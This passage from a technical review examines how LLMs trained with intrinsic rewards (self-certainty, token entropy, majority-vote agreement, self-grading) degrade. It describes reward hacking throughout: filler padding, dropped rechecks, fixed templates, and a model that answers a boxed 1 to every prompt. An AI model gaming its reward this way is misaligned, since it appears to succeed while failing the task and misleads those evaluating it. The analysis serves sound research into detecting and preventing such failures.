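Zhao and colleagues also tried maximising self-certainty directly, without GRPO, by using its negative as the loss. Accuracy rose at first, and then the model collapsed. They say GRPO avoids this because it uses self-certainty only as a relative weight on responses.

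The difference is visible in the gradients. Let $z(v)$ be the logit of token $v$, the raw score that the network computes before turning scores into probabilities. Hold the preceding text fixed, and ignore clipping and the KL penalty. For a sampled token $y$ with advantage $\hat A$, GRPO moves the logits in the direction

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z(v)}\,\hat A\log p(y)=\hat A\,\big(\mathbf 1[v=y]-p(v)\big)$$

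Maximising self-certainty directly moves them in the direction

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z(v)}\,\mathrm{KL}(U\,\Vert\,p)=p(v)-\frac{1}{V}$$

The direct version raises the logit of every token whose probability is above $1/V$ and lowers the rest, at every position of every response, including the bad ones. When the top token's probability is already close to 1, the gradient on its logit is still close to 1, so the model can keep becoming more certain indefinitely. By contrast, GRPO's gradient on a sampled token's logit shrinks toward zero as that token's probability approaches 1.

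Entropy behaves differently as a direct loss, because its gradient shrinks as the distribution becomes concentrated. EM-FT, a variant from Agarwal and colleagues, minimises token entropy on the model's own outputs, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes it as a way to draw out reasoning ability that a model already has. The shrinking gradient may be one reason a direct entropy loss is usable, and short training may be another.

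The direct-loss experiment is strong evidence that a model can greatly increase its self-certainty score without solving more problems. It is weaker evidence against Intuitor, which updates the model differently.

### Longer runs with self-certainty

A better test of Intuitor is to train for longer. Zhao and colleagues list 58 training steps for their main 1.5B and 3B runs and 117 for the larger models. They also used a cosine schedule, which shrinks the learning rate toward zero by the end of training and tends to make the last part of any run look stable. The schedule can't fully explain this stability, since the entropy reward declined in the two-pass comparison under the same settings.

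Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, nearly repeated the Intuitor recipe but trained for 340 steps, almost six times as long as the original. They used GRPO on the MATH problems with seven rollouts per prompt, 882 responses per step and a KL coefficient of 0.005, and computed self-certainty from the current policy. With self-certainty as the only reward, the model ended up producing templates of about 100 tokens, with a token entropy between 0.03 and 0.17. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, runs with a single intrinsic reward fell to 0.0% on GSM8K by the end.

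In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in three other models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B. As they continued Intuitor training, accuracy rose and then declined on all three. In the runs they logged for the Llama model and Qwen3-1.7B, self-certainty kept increasing while validation accuracy on MATH fell to zero. Zhao and colleagues had trained the same Llama model on the same dataset and reported steady improvement, from 0.436 to 0.476. The collapse can also follow a real gain, as with Qwen3-1.7B, whose best checkpoint averaged 43.5% across twelve benchmarks, up from 39.2% before training.

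Both groups were promoting their own methods and used Intuitor as a baseline, so they had little reason to tune it carefully. Zhao and colleagues also call Intuitor sensitive to hyperparameters, and they report theirs inconsistently. Their main text gives a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and a KL coefficient of 0.005, but their table gives 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.0005. Better tuning might well have postponed the declines, but poor tuning alone seems unlikely to explain a fall to zero in two independent studies. The updated scorer blocked one exploit in one experiment, but the longer runs are good evidence that it does not prevent exploitation in general.

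Lu and colleagues also tested which tokens cause the degeneration. They ranked the tokens in each response by self-certainty and trained separate models, each rewarded on only one band of the ranking. The model rewarded on the most certain 10% of tokens improved quickly at first, then got much worse. The model rewarded on the least certain 10% kept more of its early improvement and finished with a validation accuracy of about 60%.

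A plausible explanation is that moderate padding doesn't add routine tokens to the score, which covers only the least certain 10% of the response. Suppose a response has 80 routine tokens and 20 uncertain ones. The score then covers ten tokens, all uncertain. Adding 100 routine tokens raises that to twenty, and all of them are still uncertain. Enough padding removes this protection. At 1,000 tokens in total, the score would cover 80 routine tokens and only 20 uncertain ones.

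### How researchers recognise degenerate text

Some of these outputs are obviously degenerate, such as a single character repeated for every prompt. Others are harder to spot, such as an appended problem with a correct solution, which is fluent mathematics and which a reader might take for thoroughness. A 100-token template may also read well on its own and look wrong only when compared with the responses to other prompts.

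A bad sample isn't necessarily a sign of collapse, either. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, training on self-certainty removed degenerate text that the model had produced from the start. They print the model's answers to a programming problem at several points during Intuitor training. The untrained model only copied out the placeholder "# YOUR CODE HERE", and it was still doing so at step 20. At step 30 it wrote a full plan, but the fifth and sixth items were identical. At step 40 the duplicate was gone and the program was correct.

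Most of the studies don't measure repetition directly. He and colleagues compared their five rewards on token entropy, mean response length and label accuracy, which for a confidence reward is how often the highest-scoring rollout for a prompt is correct. None of these measures counts repeated text, so the team inferred repetition from how entropy and length change together and from what the reward formula favours. Joarder and colleagues likewise describe their templates by length and entropy.

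Length and entropy can miss many of these failures. Entropy is low in both confident reasoning and filler. Mean length rises with padding and falls with templates, and it can stay flat if some responses grow while others shrink. Counting repeated phrases within each response would catch a loop, but not a problem appended after the answer or a template that repeats only across prompts. Catching those requires comparing responses across prompts or checking how much text follows the first final answer.

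Jin and colleagues tracked a repetition ratio in their code-generation experiments. It rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030 under confidence rewards, compared with 0.002 under ground-truth rewards. Responses became much shorter over the same period, so a model's output can become shorter and more repetitive at the same time.

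## Why does a similar reward shorten outputs in one study and lengthen them in another?

Averaging confidence over a response should encourage padding, as the three-response example showed, and responses mostly got longer in the runs by Zhao and colleagues and He and colleagues. Jin and colleagues also averaged over the response, using four different confidence scores, but their responses got shorter over the first 100 steps, from a mean of about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. In a parallel run on ground-truth rewards, the mean was still about 5,300 tokens at step 100.

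There is fairly good evidence that the shortened responses had lost uncertain steps, which raises average confidence, as padding also does. It is much less clear why responses got shorter in these runs but were padded in others.

### The code-generation experiments

Jin and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning samples from its much larger model R1. Such models write a long chain of thought, with a lot of checking and backtracking, before they answer. Jin and colleagues trained the model on 6,753 competitive-programming problems, using 64 prompts per step, 16 rollouts per prompt, a limit of 8,192 tokens per response, a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and no KL penalty. The four rewards were self-certainty, negative token entropy, length-normalised log-probability and probability disparity. The comparison run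 used GRPO with test cases as the reward.

| Measure | Early in training | Confidence rewards, step 100 | Ground-truth reward, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6–36.2 | 24.5 |
| Reasoning-token density | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

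If trajectory entropy here is the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, as the matching reward's formula suggests, the geometric-mean probability of a token rose from 0.35 to between 0.81 and 0.90. Under ground-truth rewards, it rose only to 0.40.

The reasoning-token figures are harder to interpret because Jin and colleagues call the measure a density in their main text and a count in their appendix. If it is a density, reasoning words made up a smaller share of the text as responses got shorter. If it is a count per response, reasoning words fell by about 60% while length fell by about 85% or more, so they made up a larger share of the remaining text. Either way, each response contained fewer reasoning words than before.

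The repetition ratio rose at least seventeenfold, and Jin and colleagues call the repetition severe. But if the ratio is a share of the text, at most 3% of a response was repeated at step 100, which is too little for padding to have been the main cause of these runs' higher rewards by then.

The ground-truth run's outputs also got shorter, by about 2,000 tokens. This makes sense with a limit of 8,192 tokens, because a response that is cut off before finishing its program fails the tests. Some of the shortening under confidence rewards may therefore have been useful. On LiveCodeBench, the negative-entropy run peaked at 16.6%, above the ground-truth run's 15.4% at step 100, but then declined. At step 80, with about 16,000 tokens allowed at test time, the ground-truth run solved 17.9% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 14.0% for negative entropy and 14.7% for length-normalised log-probability.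 The self-certainty run fell furthest, to 9.3% by step 200.

Outside programming, the shorter responses hurt performance on AIME 2024. At step 80, doubling the test-time limit raised the ground-truth model's score from 25.2% to 28.6%, but later checkpoints from the confidence runs did not improve with the higher limit. Between steps 80 and 105, the share of problems that the probability disparity model solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 76.7% to 60.0%.

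Jin and colleagues also tested whether confidence still separated correct programs from incorrect ones. Using checkpoints from step 105, they generated eight responses to each LiveCodeBench problem and computed a rank-biserial correlation for each of the four scores. This correlation is the chance that a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one, minus the chance of the reverse, so 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. All four scores separated the two groups better in the model trained on ground-truth rewards than in the model trained on self-certainty. Training on self-certainty had raised the scores of both correct and incorrect programs, and their distributions overlapped more. The other three confidence rewards had the same effect.

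Zhao and colleagues found the reverse on MATH500, where their Intuitor model separated right from wrong answers best. The two results could both hold if the separation gets worse with longer training, since most of Zhao and colleagues' runs lasted 58 steps and Jin and colleagues tested models whose responses had already collapsed. The difference between mathematics and programming could also explain the conflicting results.

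### Words that mark uncertain steps

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, examined which words disappear during this kind of training. They chose 14 "transitional words" that had high entropy and changed the direction of the reasoning, including "but", "wait", "suppose", "check" and "alternatively". While training four models on self-certainty, they measured how often these words appeared in the models' responses to MATH500 problems.

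| Training step | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.053 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 40 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 60 | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 80 | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The frequency of transitional words fell in every model, by 17% in Qwen3-4B and by more than a third in Qwen3-1.7B. The Qwen3 models started with at least seven times as many of these words as the Qwen2.5 models. Zhang and colleagues call the Qwen3 models base models, but the responses in their paper read like those of the post-trained versions, which Alibaba trained to reason at length.

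Other work on reasoning models supports the link between these words and uncertainty. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* had already linked high entropy to the points where reasoning branches. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each response were mostly words such as "maybe", "perhaps", "wait" and "check", not technical vocabulary. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports that "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm" often start a new chunk of reasoning, and that models often continue after reaching a first result. A policy that stops producing such a word may therefore also omit the hundreds of tokens that would have followed it.

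The frequencies alone don't prove that training removed reasoning steps, because padding a response with filler would also lower the frequency of transitional words, even if every one of them remained. Jin and colleagues' data are better evidence that steps were removed, because the responses also got shorter.

Accuracy is also only loosely related to the loss of transitional words. Qwen3-1.7B lost more of them in the first 20 steps than in any later 20-step period, but its MATH500 accuracy rose from 0.587 to 0.621 over those first steps, then fell to 0.532 by step 80. Zhang and colleagues explain this as a move from underconfidence to overconfidence, in which the model first stops doubting correct answers and later stops questioning wrong ones. That is plausible, but the explanation is consistent with either a rise or a fall in accuracy when transitional words are lost.

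Their printed responses illustrate both parts of the explanation. Asked for a product of eight sines, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B found the correct value, 9/256, after about 2,900 tokens. It then started checking the result another way and hit the length limit before giving a final answer. After 40 steps of training on negative entropy, it gave a short derivation and the right answer. At step 80, on a polynomial remainder problem, it added 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x, got −5x instead of −13x, and finished without checking. The untrained model had solved that problem correctly, but used up its remaining tokens on whether to write the answer as −13x + 3 or 3 − 13x.

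The counts for Qwen2.5-3B support the same conclusion. In the first 20 steps, the number of correct answers in the wrong format fell from 31 to 1, while the total number of correct answers barely changed, from 291 to 289. By step 40 the total had fallen to 261. Zhang and colleagues give this total as 235, but they appear to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers, since the separate counts in their table add up to 261 right and 235 wrong.

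### How leaving out a step raises the average

Suppose a response has a 600-token derivation with an average entropy of 0.30, followed by a 400-token recheck with an average of 0.55. The average for the whole response is 0.40. Removing the recheck lowers it to 0.30, even though the entropy of the derivation hasn't changed. The policy could also reach 0.30 by keeping the recheck and padding the response, but it would have to add about 357 tokens of filler with an average entropy of 0.02. Deleting a passage improves the score whenever the passage has a higher average entropy than the whole response.

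Rechecking may well make the model more certain of its final answer, which is why Zhao and colleagues expected confidence rewards to encourage detailed reasoning. But the final answer to a mathematics problem might be only ten of several thousand tokens, so the extra certainty barely changes the average across the output.

GRPO can also easily learn to delete rechecks. A model writes "wait" partly by chance, so some of the 16 rollouts for a prompt will contain fewer rechecks than others. If those rollouts score higher, the update makes similar outputs more likely. GRPO can reinforce padding only once a rollout happens to contain some.

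*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that suppressing "wait" during generation, where the model gave it a low probability, shortened outputs and preserved performance. Many of the rechecks that words like "wait" introduce are therefore redundant. The experiment didn't change the model's weights, so the model could still use other words to introduce a necessary recheck.

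Some developers deliberately lower entropy to shorten reasoning. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) adds an entropy-based term to GRPO to reduce overthinking, but applies it only to responses with correct answers. An intrinsic reward has no such condition, so it can reward a response as much for omitting a necessary check as for omitting a redundant one. *ETR* (2026) warns that minimising entropy across a whole chain of thought may discourage self-reflection altogether.

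Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that rewarding self-certainty, negative token entropy or length-normalised log-probability lowers the policy's entropy. The proofs don't show whether responses get longer or shorter, since padding and deletion both lower the average entropy per token.

### Which differences between the studies matter?

The runs with a negative-entropy reward are the easiest to compare, because all four groups used one.

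| Study | Starting model | Task | KL coefficient | What happened to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics | 0.005 | Grew over two passes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics | 0.005 | Training collapsed by step 40 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Mathematics | None | Padding with repeated text |
| Jin and colleagues, step 100 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Programming | None | Fell to about 1,000 tokens or fewer |
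| Jin and colleagues, step 160 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Programming | None | About 8,100 tokens |
| Jin and colleagues, with KL penalty | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Programming | 0.005 | Fell to about 1,040 tokens |

The most surprising contrast is between Jin and colleagues' results at steps 100 and 160. By steps 150 to 170, responses under three of their four rewards averaged 8,000 to 8,180 tokens, almost at the limit, with close to zero entropy. Jin and colleagues describe this as an increase from about 7,300 tokens at the start. But the peak accuracies for both entropy rewards match those in the 100-step results, so these are probably the same runs, followed for longer. If so, responses first shrank to about 1,000 tokens and then grew almost to the limit, with the same model, reward and data. Only the self-certainty run stayed short, at around 600 tokens by step 200.

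A possible explanation is that deletion leads to padding. Once a policy has dropped most of its uncertain steps, it has little left to delete, its per-token confidence is high enough to sustain long loops, and its short responses leave thousands of tokens free for filler. Accuracy at the limit was 13.3% to 13.9%, about the same as in the runs that ended short, which would fit a brief program followed by filler. This is an inference from averages, and it doesn't explain why self-certainty behaved differently.

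The length limit probably affects the order of events. A response of average length, 7,300 tokens, can grow by only about 900 tokens before it reaches the limit of 8,192. Even filler with zero entropy could lower its average entropy by no more than 11%, whereas deletion has no comparable bound. But Jin and colleagues also trained the same model with a limit of about 16,000 tokens and found that its responses still became short, so a tight limit isn't necessary for shortening.

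**The missing KL penalty** is not the cause either. When Jin and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.005, all four of their rewards still produced short responses, averaging between 1,038 and 1,460 tokens. The later growth to the length limit did not appear in these runs, nor in runs with 8 or 12 rollouts per prompt instead of 16. Jin and colleagues suggest that the strength of the gradient signal determines whether responses get shorter or longer, but some of these runs may have ended too early to show the growth. For self-certainty, the runs with fewer rollouts stopped at steps 70 and 80.

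**The task** can't be the whole explanation, because outputs have both shortened and lengthened in mathematics and in programming. Joarder and colleagues' 100-token templates came from training on mathematics, and the responses that filled the limit in Jin and colleagues' longer runs came from programming. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on self-certainty separately with mathematics and programming problems, but the programming run also had twice as many rollouts per problem, a lower learning rate and a stronger KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task. The task could still affect how strongly a run tends toward shorter or longer outputs.

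**The starting model** is a more promising explanation, though it is mostly inferred. A model that reasons at length has many uncertain passages to drop, whereas Qwen2.5-1.5B already produced repetitive text that GRPO could reinforce. However, Jin and colleagues also saw responses shorten in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, so shortening doesn't require a model that reasons at length. The shortening was less uniform in Qwen3-4B, where the self-certainty run kept responses comparatively long and scored 41.5% on LiveCodeBench, above the ground-truth run's 34.6%.

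The two Qwen2.5-3B runs are a problem for every explanation so far. Zhao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used the same starting model, reward, training problems and stated KL coefficient, and nearly the same number of rollouts per problem (seven and eight, respectively). One run produced longer responses and a steady decline, and the other broke down within 40 steps. Zhang and colleagues report extremely large gradient norms and a sudden, drastic fall in response length in such breakdowns. This looks more like unstable optimisation than a policy gradually learning to skip uncertain steps, and differences in software or learning rate could have caused it. The breakdown therefore shouldn't count as a second example of what Jin and colleagues observed.

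The effect of **GRPO's own division by length** remains untested. Zhao and colleagues' objective divides each response's contribution to the update by its number of tokens, separately from any division inside the reward. If a 500-token response has an advantage of +1 and a 5,000-token response has an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of +0.002 in the short response and −0.0002 in the long one. If the advantages swap, the weights become −0.002 and +0.0002. The short response's tokens count ten times as much either way, but the signs of the advantages still determine which response the update favours. The division could therefore change the speed of a collapse more easily than its direction. Some GRPO implementations average over all tokens in a batch instead, and none of these studies compared the two methods.

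### An experiment that could separate the explanations

As a first test, before any training, researchers could sample 16 rollouts per prompt from each starting model, score them with the same reward, and check whether longer or shorter responses to each prompt score higher. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the correlation between length and reward within each prompt should predict whether the first updates lengthen or shorten outputs. *ETR* reports that higher entropy goes with longer reasoning, but a correlation across different problems may only reflect their difficulty.

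A training experiment could then train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the Qwen2.5 model it was fine-tuned from on the same problems, with negative entropy as the reward. Each model would need runs with limits of 8,192 and 32,768 tokens, with and without GRPO's division by response length, for at least 200 steps and with several random seeds. A smaller set of runs could repeat the comparison on mathematics and with a KL penalty. If the starting model determines whether outputs shorten or lengthen, the two models' output lengths should diverge under identical settings. If the room left under the token limit matters, the distilled model should begin padding earlier under the higher limit.

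To interpret the results, the researchers would need the mean length, the number of transitional words per response, the number of tokens after the first complete answer, and the share of responses that hit the length limit. They could also use the policy from step 100 to score responses saved at step 10. If those responses still had high entropy, most of the fall in entropy would have come from writing different text. If their entropy had dropped as well, the policy would have become more certain even about the steps it no longer writes.

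## How does rewarding agreement between answers fail?

An agreement reward depends only on a response's final answer, so a policy can raise its score by giving the same answer more often, whether or not that answer is right. Padding the text or skipping uncertain steps doesn't raise the score. The typical failure is answer collapse. In the clearest published case, the model ended up answering 1 to every mathematics problem.

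### From votes to rewards

In an invented example, the policy writes eight responses to one problem, and a program extracts the final answer from each. Five responses give 12, two give 15 and one gives 20. Under the majority-vote reward that Zuo and colleagues use in TTRL, 12 becomes the label, so the five matching responses earn 1 and the others earn 0. The label lasts for one update, and when the problem comes up again, a new vote among the updated policy's responses sets the label.

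The most common answer becomes the label even if it gets very few votes, as can happen on hard problems. On AIME 2024, the most common answer from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B made up 16.6% of its responses.

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* replaces this all-or-nothing vote with a graded one. Its method, Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), clusters responses whose answers mean the same thing and rewards each response with the fraction of the group that falls in its cluster. For mathematics, pattern-matching rules assign the clusters. For free-form questions, a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters judges whether two final answers imply each other, ignoring the reasoning before them. EMPO can therefore reward agreement on questions where answers rarely match word for word.

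| Answer | Responses | Majority-vote reward | Advantage | EMPO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | 0.625 | +0.76 |
| 15 | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | 0.25 | −1.07 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | 0.125 | −1.68 |

Both rewards reinforce the leading answer almost equally, but EMPO penalizes the runner-up less and the rarest answer more. The two rewards differ more when there is a tie. If four responses give 12 and four give 15, Zuo and colleagues' pseudo-code uses whichever answer comes first in the list as the label, so which half gets reinforced is a matter of chance. EMPO gives all eight responses a reward of 0.5, so every advantage is zero.

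EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, slightly above the 46.8% from GRPO with known answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, it raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1%, compared with 54.5% for the supervised run. In the published training curves, accuracy rises as disagreement falls and doesn't later decline. That run skipped prompts on which the model's answers were too scattered or too uniform, so it doesn't show how the reward behaves without that filter.

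### Why wrong labels do little harm at first

A wrong label doesn't make every reward wrong. Let $m$ be the share of responses that give the most common answer, and $c$ the share that give the correct one. If the label is wrong, the reward is wrong for the responses that match it and for the correct responses. All the other responses are wrong and earn 0, as they should. The share of accurate rewards for that problem is therefore

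$$1-m-c$$

Zuo and colleagues call this effect "Lucky Hit". At the start of their AIME 2024 run, the voted label was correct for only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards were accurate. So $m+c$ must have averaged only about 0.13 on the problems with wrong labels.

The TTRL paper gives this as a main reason why the method works on problems that the model usually gets wrong. But the 92% reward accuracy overstates how useful the rewards are. Suppose 4 of 32 responses agree on a wrong answer, 1 is correct and the other 27 are scattered. Then 84% of the rewards are accurate, but GRPO gives an advantage of +2.65 to each of the four matching responses and −0.38 to each of the others, including the correct one, so it reinforces only that wrong answer. The gains on AIME 2024 probably came mostly from correctly labelled problems, and from habits learned on one problem that also helped on others.

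The effect also depends on disagreement between responses. As the policy becomes more consistent, $m$ rises, and if every response gives the same wrong answer, every reward for that problem is wrong.

### The same answer for every prompt

Adding filler tokens to a response doesn't change the answer it votes for. Length affects the reward only when a response reaches the token limit before stating an answer, because it then can't match the majority-vote label. The resulting pressure to finish within the limit can be useful. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the easiest problems in MATH-500, its mean response length fell from 2,339 tokens to 624, and its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%.

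A policy that answers "1" to every prompt can earn the same full reward for agreement as a policy that solves every problem. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the policy gives answer $j$ to a prompt. With many rollouts, the average majority-vote reward approaches the largest $p_j$, and the average EMPO reward approaches $\sum_j p_j^2$. Both reach their maximum of 1 only when a single answer has all the probability. Neither formula depends on which answer is correct or compares one prompt with another.

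Once all the rollouts for a prompt agree, every GRPO advantage is zero, so the reward produces no update from that prompt. The reward also penalizes small departures from agreement. If 31 of 32 rollouts give the same wrong answer and the last gives the correct one, GRPO assigns +0.18 to each of the 31 and −5.57 to the correct one. EMPO produces the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale between the two methods' rewards. Only the KL penalty or a change learned from other prompts can then pull the policy back toward the correct answer. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "extinction window" for the period in which the correct answer loses its lead and majority voting stops rewarding it.

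This explains how a policy can settle on a wrong answer to one problem, but not why it would give the same answer to every problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority voting drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, and He and colleagues prove a similar convergence theorem, but both results apply to each prompt separately.

A likely reason for answer collapse is that all prompts share the same weights. An update that makes "1" more probable on some problems can make it slightly more probable on others. On a hard problem, where the leading answer may have only a sixth of the votes, a small general preference for "1" could make it the most common answer. The reward would then strengthen that preference, making "1" more likely to win on the next hard problem. This is an inference from how the reward works, but it would explain why hard problem sets seem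 especially prone to collapse.

### The model that always answered 1

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) documents such a collapse from beginning to end. Its method, Self-Rewarded Training, uses the same majority-vote reward as TTRL. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 16 prompts per step with 32 rollouts each, and used every rollout both in the vote and to update the model. Instead of GRPO, they used RLOO, which subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

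They trained separate models on three sets of competition problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past AIME papers, and the 17,398 in DAPO, which they consider harder than MATH. They tested each model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, another mathematics competition, and averaged the results over 32 responses per question.

On MATH and the AIME exams, peak accuracy was about the same as in parallel supervised runs, which were trained on known answers. On DAPO, test accuracy at first rose about as fast as in the supervised run. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the supervised run's final performance, and then fell sharply while the supervised run kept improving.

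By step 1,200, the model answered every prompt with a boxed 1 surrounded by a few incoherent tokens. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it printed the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. The correct answer is eight. Before training, the model had started a sensible derivation for the same problem but had run out of tokens.

Shafayat and colleagues call this reward hacking, and they give three pieces of evidence:

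- The majority-vote reward jumped at about the time that test accuracy collapsed.
- The KL divergence from the original model rose sharply at the same point.
- The printed responses had almost nothing to do with the prompts.

The jump in reward is the most convincing of the three signs, because a policy damaged by noisy updates would probably scatter its answers and lose reward. The rise in divergence shows only that the policy had moved far from the reference model. The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this. With its coefficient of 0.001, a response's divergence would have to rise by 400 to cancel a gain of 0.4 in reward.

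A further experiment supports their explanation. They had the untrained model vote on every problem in advance, saved the winning answers as labels, and trained a new policy against them. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to that of Self-Rewarded Training. Always answering 1 would no longer earn full reward, because it would match only the saved labels that were 1. Zuo and colleagues credit updated labels with helping TTRL improve beyond the original model's majority-vote accuracy, but in this experiment updating the labels made training less stable and added little accuracy.

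Freezing the source of the reward had the opposite effect in Zhao and colleagues' experiment with self-certainty. The policy exploited the frozen scorer, while training with the updated scorer stayed stable. The results probably differ because saved labels set a separate target for each problem, like an imperfect answer key, whereas a frozen confidence scorer will score any text, so one kind of predictable padding can raise the score on every prompt.

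Shafayat and colleagues describe the collapsed model's text as very high in entropy and essentially random, whereas confidence rewards push token entropy down. Voting does not reward coherent reasoning once the policy can reach agreement without it. Monitoring only for low token entropy would miss this collapse.

Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO, although it stayed stable on MATH and had mixed results on the AIME papers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed on MATH when training continued for more than two passes over the data. But in a run on only the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the rollouts came to agree on nearly every question and accuracy stayed high. Different questions must have kept different answers, so such agreement doesn't always lead the model to give every question the same answer.

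### Voting compared with known answers

In He and colleagues' run on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. This run also used the DAPO problems. They tested the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, with 32 responses per question. Early in training, it matched or beat the parallel run rewarded using known answers on all three benchmarks, and its token entropy fell faster.

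They also measured reward accuracy, the share of rewards that agreed with the answer key, and it fell as well. Part of that fall may not reflect worse labels. Suppose 60% of labels are right throughout training. If $m+c$ starts at 0.3 on the problems with wrong labels, reward accuracy starts at 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88%. If the rollouts then become unanimous on every problem, reward accuracy falls to 60% even though the labels are the same. The falling benchmark scores are therefore stronger evidence of damage than the falling reward accuracy.

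The decline was gradual, unlike the sharp fall in Shafayat and colleagues' run. When He and colleagues then tried many other settings, nearly all of them eventually led to a decline. Even an extended run with the most stable combination they found ended in collapse.

### Evidence from 2026

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found answer collapse outside mathematics. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on physics, chemistry and biology problems, with majority voting as the reward. Accuracy improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as the policy converged toward a single output that maximised agreement.

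Rahman and colleagues had used an answer key to remove every problem that the model solved in none or all of 16 attempts, which should have made collapse less likely. The model sometimes solved each of the remaining problems, but not necessarily often enough for the right answer to win the vote. Among the models they tested, only those with extra mathematical pretraining improved under majority voting.

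Label quality doesn't have to decline during training. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that the labels a model assigned to its own training problems became steadily more accurate over three rounds, as its answers became more consistent. However, the system also trains on some problems with known answers and selects which of its own labels to use, so the result doesn't show what voting does alone.

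Taking more rollouts solves only part of the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, attribute errors in the label to chance variation from sampling only a few responses, which more rollouts reduce, and to bias in the policy when its most probable answer is wrong, which they don't. The paper argues that this bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

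For example, suppose a policy gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered answers otherwise. With 8 rollouts, the correct answer gets more votes than that wrong answer about 29% of the time. With 64 rollouts, this falls to about 15%, and with enough rollouts the wrong answer almost always wins. Sampling more rollouts makes the label more stable, but in this case it also makes the label more likely to be wrong.

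Later versions of TTRL mostly share this limitation. They filter or reweight the votes, but according to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most still depend on how often an answer appears. *MS-TTRL* addresses problems with several correct solutions. If two different answers are both right, a simple vote makes only the more common one the label, and training pushes the policy away from the other.

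## Does a model that judges its own work fail in the same way?

A model that judges its own work fails somewhat differently from one trained on a confidence or agreement reward. Those rewards follow fixed formulas, so researchers can often work out in advance which outputs they favour. When a model grades its own responses in writing, the bias depends on what that model tends to rate highly. In the best-known experiments, responses grew longer or scores rose gradually toward the maximum, while the later models still won more comparisons. A model that labels a whole dataset can fail more obviously, by giving every item the same label.

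### Grading by prompt

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with some human data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written replies to instructions and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. Each round of self-training then had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts, and the current policy writes four responses to each.
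2. The policy grades every response out of 5 against a written rubric. It does this three times, and the average is the reward.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair, unless their scores tie.
4. Training on the pairs produces the next policy, which writes and grades the responses in the next round.

The training step uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with winning response $y_w$ and losing response $y_l$, DPO minimises

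$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

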